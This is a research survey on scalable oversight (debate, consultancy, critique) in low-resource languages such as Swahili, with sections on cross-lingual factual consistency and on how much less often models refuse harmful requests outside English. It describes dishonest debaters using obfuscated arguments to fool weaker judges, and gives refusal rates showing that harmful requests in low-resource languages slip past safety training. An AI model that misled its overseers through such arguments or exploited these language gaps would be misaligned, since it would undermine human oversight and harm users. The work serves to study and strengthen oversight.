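# Scalable oversight when judges and models work in low-resource languages

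## Oversight methods and low-resource languages

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that help a weaker judge check the work of a more capable AI system. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and the help usually comes from AI too. For example, a second system may argue the opposite case or write a critique of the answer. Researchers have tried these methods almost only in English. Many people who might come to rely on them read a low-resource language, which is one with little digital text for training models. Models tend to be less competent and less thoroughly safety-trained in these languages.

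The need for scalable oversight arises from how models are ordinarily trained. Developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, then train the model to give more answers like those. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that this practice can continue only if the feedback stays accurate once AI systems reach and pass expert level. A judge who approves a fluent but wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it. Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe the task as supervising language models for truthfulness in domains that the human supervisors do not fully understand.

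The difficulty continues after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that in everyday use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Suppose a Swahili-speaking nurse in a small clinic asks an AI system how often a young child may take a certain syrup. The system answers, in Swahili, "three times a day", and gives reasons. The nurse has to decide whether the answer is right using her years of practice and the English leaflet from the box, with no pharmacist to telephone.

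### From direct judging to debate

In direct judging, the nurse reads the question and the answer, compares them with what she knows, and accepts or rejects the answer without help. Experimenters usually simplify this to a choice between two possible answers. Kenton and colleagues treat the judge's unaided score as the baseline that an oversight method should beat.

Consultancy adds one AI system that argues for one answer. The judge reads the argument, questions the consultant over a few rounds, and then decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. Experimenters usually assign the consultant its answer, and half the time they assign the wrong one. This makes the consultant a bad adviser by design, and Kenton and colleagues concede that debate may look good against it for that reason. In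 open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to what happens when a nurse types "are you sure?" to a chatbot.

Debate brings in an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which they can support their own answer or attack the other's.
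4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each system for winning.

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way of training models. Once training is over, the system can stop after step 2, and the nurse would see only an answer, with no debate. Most experiments so far skip the training. They prompt existing models to play the two sides and measure how often the judge picks the right answer, as a proxy for whether training with debate would work as proposed.

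In critique, a single AI critic examines an answer and states what is wrong or right in it, and the judge sees the question, the answer and the critic's statement before deciding. Irving and colleagues treat pointing out flaws as a step between direct judging and debate. A claimed flaw may itself be mistaken, somebody then has to point that out, and the exchange grows into a debate. The literature does not strictly separate the terms "critique" and "debate". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes debates in which the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's stance or argument, which is close to critique as defined here.

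### Why debate might favour the truth

The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on one assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth, and the judge can learn from the exchange without being able to find the answer alone. They add that whether the assumption holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

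In one of their examples of how the mechanism could work, Alice claims to have counted the prime numbers below a billion. The judge cannot recount them, but can require Alice to say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper. If her total is false, at least one of the two figures is false, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again names the false part, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Bob only has to know where the error is at each step and never has to show the judge the whole count.

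The general result follows the same pattern. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, meaning that the time needed grows polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can settle the questions that H(q) settles. With one AI system supplying evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) says yes". With an opponent who replies y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) says yes", so the evidence must convince the judge despite the best available reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. People are not algorithms, and training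 is not guaranteed to produce optimal play.

Several things could break the assumption. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case whose flaw the opponent can find only by guessing. Bob's advantage in the prime-counting game then disappears. The same document mentions an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that a compelling lie might beat the correct answer on vaguer questions, such as which of two immigration policies is better for society. OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), acknowledges that people may judge badly even when the debaters have reduced the dispute to its simplest point, either because they lack the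 ability or because they believe what they want to believe. Results from later experiments vary with the task.

Suppose a nurse is judging a debate between two AI systems about a dosage. One says three doses a day, the other says two, and after a few exchanges they disagree about what one line of the English leaflet permits. The debate has helped her if she can read and understand that line, but if she reads English with difficulty, she still has nothing she can check.

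### What counts as a low-resource language

Swahili has many millions of speakers, but it is a low-resource language by every definition discussed below. The term concerns what is available to train and test models, and speakers are only part of that. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers that use the term and found no agreed meaning. The most common criterion was a lack of data. Others were money and politics, a shortage of trained researchers or devices, and how much say a community has in the technology built for it.

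Studies that need a precise cutoff for "low-resource" mostly base it on how much data a language has. They usually start from the taxonomy in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets listed in the main research catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text, measured by Wikipedia pages. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, while class 0 has 2,191 languages with virtually no digital text. Swahili is in class 2, a group of 19 languages with a small set of labelled data.

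The taxonomy sets no cutoff for "low-resource", and later researchers have used different ones. Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, a survey of AI judges, count classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) counts only classes 0 to 2 and puts class 3 in a middle tier. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, instead of using the taxonomy. They count a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. These definitions give different results for four languages.

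| Language | Joshi class | If classes 0–3 are low | If classes 0–2 are low and 3 is middle | By share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2 | low | low | low |
| Thai | 3 | low | middle | medium |
| Hindi | 4 | high | high | medium |
| Basque | 4 | high | high | not in the study |

Basque, perhaps surprisingly, is in class 4 of the table with Russian and Korean, so *Mitigating Translationese Bias* lists it in the same high-resource tier as English. The cutoff for "low-resource" also affects survey results. Of the 33 papers that Doğruöz and colleagues examined, 19 include at least one low-resource language if class 3 counts as low-resource, but only 13 do if it doesn't.

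Which languages count as low-resource also changes over time. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers the term "low-resourced" because it describes a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has. The Joshi classes date from 2020, before the current generation of language models, and Doğruöz and colleagues keep them mainly because they are widely cited. Swahili is still rare on the web. In July 2026, W3Techs' *Usage of Swahili as content language broken down by server-side programming languages* (2026) put it at less than 0.1% of websites whose language is known. English was at 49.6% in February, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

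A result for "low-resource languages" that rests mostly on Thai and Indonesian is therefore weak evidence about Swahili, and Swahili results may overstate how well a method works in the more than 2,400 languages in classes 0 and 1.

### Several languages in one task

An oversight task described as "in Swahili" can involve several languages. The question and the evidence may be in different languages, as when the nurse asks in Swahili about a leaflet in English. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and that text may be in English even when the answer is in Swahili. Debaters or critics may also argue in one language, perhaps English, while the judge reads a translation in another.

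An experiment that compares an all-English run with an all-Swahili run changes the language of every step at once. If the judge is less accurate in Swahili, the model may have misunderstood the question, reasoned worse, or made a sound point in Swahili too clumsy to persuade. An AI judge may also have misread a good argument. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the language of one step and keep the others fixed.

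The gap between judge and model is also of a different kind in low-resource languages. In English-language experiments, researchers create the gap deliberately, either by hiding a source text from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it, or by giving everyone the same information and choosing a weaker model as judge. Kenton and colleagues used both designs. In each, the debaters have more of the information or ability needed to answer the question, and the judge knows nothing important that they don't.

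The nurse does not fit that picture. She very likely knows Swahili better than the model does. She also knows which word mothers in her district use for a child's wheeze, which brands the local shop stocks, and whether "a spoon" at home means the measuring spoon from the box. But the model very likely knows more pharmacology, so she might catch that the Swahili answer has garbled the unit of the dose and still miss that the dose is wrong for the child's weight. She ought to defer to the AI system on some claims and overrule it on others, sometimes within a single sentence of advice.

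This is also a reason to be careful with experiments that use AI models in place of human judges. A small model judging in Swahili presumably knows less about the subject than the debaters and lacks a native speaker's command of the language to make up for it. The gap between this judge and the debaters differs from the nurse's, so the model's score could overestimate or underestimate how well she would do.

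### Safety research in English, 2020 to 2024

The best count of which languages safety research has studied comes from Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language technology. They read nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded which languages the rest covered.

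| Year | English only | Any other language, alone or with others |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, which is right in absolute numbers, as the difference between the columns grew from 5 papers to 83. But the share of papers that went beyond English rose from 14% in 2020, when there were only seven papers in total, to 23% in 2024, about the same as in 2023.

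Chinese came second to English, with roughly a tenth as many papers. Swahili appeared mostly in studies that covered many languages at once, which leave little room to examine problems specific to Swahili. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, alongside about thirty other languages. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment, which includes training from human feedback, and in work on jailbreaking, the design of prompts that get around a model's refusals. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they had studied, while every other paper did.

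The survey searched for only two keywords, so it will have missed relevant papers, and its count stops at the end of 2024. It also leaves out the large machine-learning conferences. Yong and colleagues chose the ACL venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at those conferences, so the English share of safety research as a whole may well have been higher than the share they found.

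Developers' documents showed a similar pattern. Yong and colleagues found published system reports for 24 of the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Twenty of these models supported a wide range of languages, but developers reported safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) in more than one language for only five.

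## Whether models give the same facts in every language

Suppose the nurse asks an AI system her question about the syrup in both Swahili and English, and it answers "three times a day" in Swahili and "twice a day" in English. Researchers study this as cross-lingual consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. In practice, she would see only one answer and have no warning that the other exists.

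### Consistency and accuracy

Accuracy concerns one language at a time. Imagine a model that answers 100 questions in both languages, with these results:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

One common measure, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, use, is the overlap between the two sets of right answers, also known as the Jaccard index:

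overlap = (right in both languages) ÷ (right in at least one language)

Here that is 45 ÷ (80 + 50 − 45) = 45 ÷ 85, or 53%.

The two accuracy scores alone do not determine the overlap. With 80 and 50 right answers, the number right in both languages could be anywhere from 30 to 50, which puts the overlap between 30% and 62.5%. If errors in the two languages were independent, it would be about 44%. A model that scored 80 in each language would have an overlap of only 60% if it missed a different 20 questions in each. The model also gets 5 questions right only in Swahili, so its Swahili knowledge is not just a subset of its English knowledge.

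Overlap ignores the 15 questions that the model gets wrong in both languages. On some of these it may give the same wrong answer twice, and a nurse who compared the two answers would be reassured by the agreement. Total consistency includes such cases. It is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in every language tested, with separate figures for right and wrong answers. Another measure, RankC, compares whole rankings. If a model ranks four options A, B, C, D in English and B, A, C, D in Swahili, its top choices differ but its top two are the same pair. RankC calculates the fraction of options shared in the top one, the top two and so on, then takes a weighted average, so similar rankings get partial credit even when their top choices differ.

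### PolyFact and training for consistency

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) measures this on a large scale, using 58,807 facts from the database Wikidata, each turned into a four-option question in the same 12 languages. An AI model wrote the questions, and the researchers threw out about 41% of the original candidates. In the first version, a simple rule that always picked the option most often correct elsewhere in the data scored 70%. The rule works equally well in every language, so a model that had learned it would have looked consistent without knowing the facts. After the researchers redrew the wrong options, the rule scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

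Names caused the most trouble in Swahili. The researchers found that 6.9% of the Swahili answer labels they considered risky were wrong, compared with 3.6% overall, typically because the translation had treated a proper name as an ordinary word. They removed the wrong labels they found, but AI models did most of the checking, with human spot checks and no systematic review by native speakers, so some of the measured Swahili gap may still come from bad Swahili questions.

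The gap is still large. The researchers tested two open 7-billion-parameter models from 2024: OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, and Qwen 2.5, which is more multilingual. OLMo scored 76% in English and 34% in Swahili, while Qwen scored 69% and 35%. Qwen gave the right answer in all 12 languages for only 5.3% of the facts. Its average for the study's low-resource group of Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili was 42%, which overstates its accuracy in Swahili because it scored 59% in Indonesian, higher than in Chinese or Japanese.

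The researchers then compared four ways of training the models on these facts:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO trains the model to spread its probabilities over the options in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align uses the model's own behaviour in English as the pattern for the other languages.
- Their own variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model answer each question in all 12 languages, eight times over. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong option 0, and an answer that is not among the options loses half a point. A full set of 12 right answers earns a bonus point. The model learns only from facts on which the eight attempts earn different rewards.

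The table shows Qwen's results in percent. For the last column, the model had to write its own answer rather than choose from options, in ten languages (not including Swahili) that were left out of the training.

| Training | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | Same right answer in all 12 | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Free recall, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 34.7 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 35.8 |
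| SFT | 75.4 | 40.5 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 72.0 | 41.2 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 73.1 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 39.0 |
| GRPO variant | 73.4 | 37.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 44.0 |

DCO more than doubled the share of facts that Qwen got right in every language, and it nearly doubled the share that Qwen got wrong in the same way in every language. On OLMo, that second share rose from 1.5% to 4.1%. This is unsurprising because DCO aims for agreement, and answers that agree can still be false. Von Rad and colleagues warn that better cross-lingual recall may also spread false associations. Their GRPO variant did best at free recall on Qwen, but CM-Align beat it on OLMo.

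None of the four methods narrowed the gap between Swahili and English by much. On Qwen, the gap was 34 points before training. Three of the methods widened it slightly because English gained more than Swahili, and DCO reduced it to 31.

The best Swahili score came from a procedure that the researchers otherwise advise against for multilingual models. They trained Qwen further on parallel text, mostly talks translated into several languages, with extra English–Swahili sentence pairs, and then applied SFT. Swahili accuracy reached 48.6% while English stayed at 75%. But free recall was 12 to 17 points lower than with SFT alone. The model had therefore become better at recognising the right Swahili answer among four but probably worse at producing one, which is what a nurse typing a question into a chatbot needs it to do.

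### Comparing answers over repeated samples

A model's answer can also vary within one language, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) therefore asked each question ten times in each language at each of two randomness settings. The AI model GPT-5.1 put the answers into a standard English form, and the study then compared how often each answer came up.

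The study measures the difference between two such sets of frequencies by the Jensen–Shannon distance. Call the frequencies in two languages P and Q, and let M be their average, (P + Q) ÷ 2. The distance is

√( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ),

where KL(P‖M) adds up, over all answers, the frequency in P times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the frequency in P and the frequency in M. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two languages have no answer in common.

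One item in the data concerns the citizenship of Boris Spassky, the Soviet chess champion who became a French citizen. Suppose a model answers "Russia" eight times and "France" twice in English, but gives each answer five times in Spanish. The average across the two languages is 65% "Russia" and 35% "France", and the distance between the two sets of answers is 0.27. If the model had been asked only once in each language, it could easily have answered "Russia" both times, which would have hidden the difference.

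Across four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, the mean distance ran from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was highest for people's occupations, at 0.41, and lowest for capital cities, at 0.13. Part of this distance is noise, because if a model is evenly split between two answers, two batches of ten samples in the same language will typically lie about 0.15 apart by chance. Manev points out that the pattern held at both settings of randomness, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences between topics, but the smaller distances deserve little weight. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean an error, since Manev deliberately chose topics on which several answers can be right. Manev tested only English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean.

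Manev then tried to make one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to prompt it to take the perspective of a typical person raised in the country concerned. Another was steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it answers. Manev computed the vector as the average difference between the activations for answers preferred in the other language and for answers preferred in English.

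On questions where English and Bulgarian answers diverged, the prompt cut the distance between them from 0.58 to 0.49, and steering cut it to 0.50. But steering was much riskier for ordinary facts. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened results on 182 of these facts and improved them on 36, while the prompt left results nearly unchanged.

Manev concludes that inconsistency is at least partly a selection problem, in which the model has more than one answer available and the language of the question determines which one it gives. The results support this for facts with several acceptable answers in well-resourced languages. They are weaker evidence for cases such as a dosage that the model may never have learned to express in Swahili.

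### Why the answers differ

One explanation is that models fail to connect names across languages. A model that does not connect the Japanese name for France with what it has stored about France cannot use that knowledge when the question is in Japanese. Liu and colleagues tested this on 12 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 2,619 facts in 17 languages, which did not include Swahili or Yoruba. For every pair of languages, they asked the model to translate the names in each fact and separately asked it for the fact. Language pairs with better translation of the subject's name also had more overlap in correct answers, with correlations above 0.7 in all 12 models. When a model failed to translate either name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time.

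The correlation by itself proves little, since a model that has read more Korean will be better at both tasks. The researchers' other experiment is more convincing because it changed only the name in each question, adding the English version in brackets after the original. Overlap rose from 39% to 55% in the largest OLMo model and from 78% to 83% in the largest Gemma model.

Their counts also suggest that this explanation matters less as models improve. Each model faced about 356,000 combinations of a fact and a pair of languages. The largest Gemma model failed to give the right answer in both languages in about 127,000 of them, but it failed at every translation of the names in only about 1,000. For the smallest OLMo model, the figures were 314,000 and 145,000. Unrecognised names could therefore account for nearly half of the weak model's failures and about 1% of the strong one's. The test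 was lenient, since a model passed if it got one of four translations right, and a stricter test would attribute more failures to names.

A model may also go wrong when it has to put the answer into words. Von Rad and colleagues traced how highly OLMo ranked possible answers at each layer. In a Spanish example, "London" rose near the top in the later layers, while the correct word, "Londres", stayed far down the ranking. After GRPO training, the Spanish form overtook the English one. The researchers treat these analyses as correlational, and they did not trace a Swahili example.

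A different explanation is that models store or process some facts separately by language. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) tested four models on factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and machine-translated into English. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean and 68% in English. It and GPT-4o mini did better in the original language on all three sets. Llama 3.1 70B and a Mistral model did so in Chinese and Korean, but not in Arabic. The cases where models did better in the original language correspond to the 5 questions answered correctly only in Swahili.

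Poor translation could explain part of the difference. To see how the language of thought affects recall, Kang and Kim also told the models to think in the original language while answering the English version. Gemini recovered less than 2 of the 10 points it had lost on the Korean questions. But it still had to work from the translated question, and an instruction to "think in Korean" may not change its internal processing much. The small gain therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from separate storage and how much from translation.

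*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) tests whether a model's predictions change when only the name in an English sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", is replaced with its form in one of 52 other languages. The predictions changed more when the other language was unlike English, and a different script mattered most for two of the three types of model tested. Larger models were not much more consistent. The researchers also copied internal activations from the all-English sentence into the mixed one, which should repair the predictions if those activations cause the inconsistency. This helped in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but failed in one with 8 billion. All the models in the study are now old or small.

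These explanations can all be true at once. Trouble with names or wording fits the 35 questions that the imaginary model gets right only in English, and storing facts separately for each language fits the 5 it gets right only in Swahili. The experiment with English names in brackets is the best evidence for any of them, but none of these studies includes a Swahili version.

### The strongest models

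Developers' own tests show that the gap has narrowed, mostly where it used to be widest. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a test of school science questions translated into five African languages. GPT-4 scored 90% in English, 84% in Swahili and 32% in Yoruba, the last not far above guessing. GPT-4o scored 95%, 87% and 66%. The gap between English and Yoruba halved, while the gap between English and Swahili grew by about 2 points.

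Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's scores as a percentage of the same model's score in English. On exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, which professional translators had put into 14 languages, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 90% of its English score in Swahili and 80% in Yoruba. The weakest model in the table reached 78% and 53%, compared with 65% and 46% for the weakest model in an earlier version. So smaller and cheaper models have improved too, but the choice of model still made a large difference in Yoruba.

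By September 2026 the averages were much higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports scores of 94.0% for that model and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 on Global-MMLU, which extends the same exam to 42 languages, among them Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. A high average can include much lower scores in some languages. A model that scored 96% in 34 languages and 85.5% in the other eight would still average 94%. Anthropic's newer table, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, also uses Global-MMLU, so a higher average there would not by itself show that the gap had closed. These 2026 results are all for Claude models, and results for OpenAI's and Google's models may differ.

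A model that is highly accurate in two languages must also be fairly consistent between them. If it gets 96 of 100 questions right in English and 86 in Swahili, it must get at least 82 right in both. The low consistency of the 7-billion-parameter models on *PolyFact* is therefore no guide to how consistent Fable 5.1 would be on exam questions. It may be a better guide to harder or more obscure questions, where even strong models often fail and their answers can differ more between languages. A translated exam also leaves out much of what the nurse asks about, such as the brands in her local shop.

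### Two debaters with the same false belief

Debate relies on an opponent who can identify what is wrong with an answer. If both debaters are copies of one model and work in Swahili, they are likely to share its Swahili errors. Suppose the model gives the same wrong dose in nine out of ten Swahili samples. Two copies that answer independently will both give that dose 81% of the time, and in those cases a nurse judging the debate will see no disagreement. An experimenter can assign one copy the right dose to defend, but that copy may still be unable to produce the fact that would show the other dose is wrong.

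In the example with 100 questions, the model gets 50 wrong in Swahili. It answers 35 of those correctly in English, so asking in English as well might reveal the error. It gets the other 15 wrong in English too. If it gives the same wrong answer in both languages, a nurse who checks will become more confident in the wrong dose.

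## Whether models refuse the same requests in every language

Models can also differ between languages in which requests they refuse. For example, a model might refuse to help forge a prescription when asked in English but help when asked in Swahili. The refusal gap is the difference between languages in how often a model refuses the same harmful requests. It is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model also refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have no gap but would be unable to help with harmless requests.

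### The gap in three small open models

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models from 2024 the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The requests were mostly machine-translated from English. The table shows the percentage of harmful and of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmful, Swahili | Harmless, low-resource |
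|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 86.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 22.9 | 13.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 9.8 |

The low-resource group consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Most of the drop in refusals occurs between the medium- and low-resource groups, and its size depends heavily on the model. Gemma refused harmful requests in Swahili almost as often as Qwen did in English, while Qwen refused only 4.4% of them in Amharic.

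GPT-4o mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. To check its labels, human annotators labelled 600 replies in the six low-resource languages with the help of machine translations. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o mini had counted a refusal where the annotators saw none, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than the table shows.

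The grader's instructions were to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so the average refusal rate of 43.9% doesn't mean that the models gave harmful help in the other 56% of cases.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

The gap may arise because the model fails to detect that a Swahili request is harmful, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. The replies look the same either way, so Aziz and colleagues examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a request.

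They averaged the activations for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction v that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". If h(x) is the list of activations for a request x, its harmfulness score is

s(x) = h(x) · v,

which measures how far the request lies along that direction. The researchers then applied the score to the low-resource languages, which had played no part in finding v.

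Harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones. In most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused, a randomly chosen harmful request scored above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time (an AUC above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance). But the same harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

Suppose a model tends to refuse when the score passes 5. Harmful requests in English average 7 and harmless ones 2, while in Swahili the averages are 4 and 1. A cutoff of 2.5 would separate the Swahili requests well, but the model answers most of the harmful ones because they score below 5. When the researchers artificially raised the scores, refusals became more frequent, and lower-resource languages needed a larger increase in score.

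This shows that the models have some information about harm in these languages. It is weaker evidence that they recognise harm as well as they do in English, since a lower score could mean weaker recognition. The harmful requests also came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two sets differ in subject and wording, which may account for some of the separation.

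Results from languages with even fewer resources further support the idea that models fail to recognize harmful requests. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 14B refused 95% of harmful requests in English, 75% in Belarusian, 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. Ivanova also measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests with silhouette scores, which compare the distance between two groups of points with the spread inside each group. A score near 1 means clean separation and a score near 0 means overlap. The scores were 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir.

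The two studies can both be right, because groups with a silhouette score near 0 can overlap in most respects while most harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones along one direction. Ivanova also found a signal related to refusal in Bashkir, but later in the model's processing than in English. Her study covers one model and relies on machine translations that no native speaker checked.

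Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, favour the view that models understand the harmful requests they fail to refuse. In small open models, they traced connections between the units that become active when the model refuses. Models tended to be safer in languages that shared more of these connections with English. As evidence that comprehension is not the problem, they describe a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. The example is suggestive, but a model can understand a simple question and still miss what makes another request harmful.

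### Moving the threshold

If harmful requests merely score too low, lowering the threshold for each language should help. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations, using ten harmfulness directions instead of one, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Their method pushed the activations towards refusal when the classifier labelled a request harmful and away from refusal when it labelled the request harmless.

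The average refusal rate for harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Scores on a multilingual exam hardly changed. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful Swahili requests rose from 23% to 57%. The examples from the target language mattered most for Llama, which became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the method was used without them.

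About a third of harmful requests still got through, for different reasons in each model. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had labelled the request harmless, so a better classifier might fix most of them. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had labelled the request correctly but the push had not produced a refusal. Amharic was an extreme case, where the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests but Qwen failed to refuse most of these (52% of all harmful requests). Given how the grader counted replies, some of those may have been garbled rather than harmful.

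The method also requires access to a model's activations, which users of closed models such as Claude or GPT do not have.

### Larger and newer models

Closed models don't all follow the same pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese. Most models were run at several randomness settings, making 61 configurations, and ten replies were sampled for each of 315 prompts in each language. An AI grader scored how safe each reply was, so the study measures unsafe replies rather than missing refusals.

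To separate the possible causes of an unsafe reply, the researchers borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. They model the probability of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ its adjustment for the language;
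- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole;
- τ is the added difficulty of this prompt in this language;
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the model replies safely 88% of the time in English. If Swahili adds 0.5 for the language and 1 for the prompt, the model replies safely only 62% of the time.

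Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest rate of unsafe replies in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude, so they represent far fewer than 22 independent models. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok only looked safer in other languages because it had failed to understand the prompts, but they found incomprehension in 2.2% of replies. They have no confirmed explanation. GPT models often had their highest rate of unsafe replies in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

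Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although mistranslation produced some of the most extreme cases, such as a prompt in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers rated the translations only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, so poor translation may matter more in studies of less-resourced languages. Zhang and colleagues also found that replies to the same prompt were more often a mix of safe and unsafe in low-resource languages. A single refusal in Swahili is therefore weaker evidence than one in English that the model will refuse the same prompt again.

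*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and separates off-target replies from refusals. It contains harmful prompts in English and seven African languages. Some prompts are translated from an existing English test, and others were written about African settings. An AI grader labelled each reply as a refusal, harmful, or off-target (neither). The table gives percentages of replies, with English before the arrow and the average for six African languages after it.

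| Model | Refused | Harmful | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 8.4 → 12.6 |
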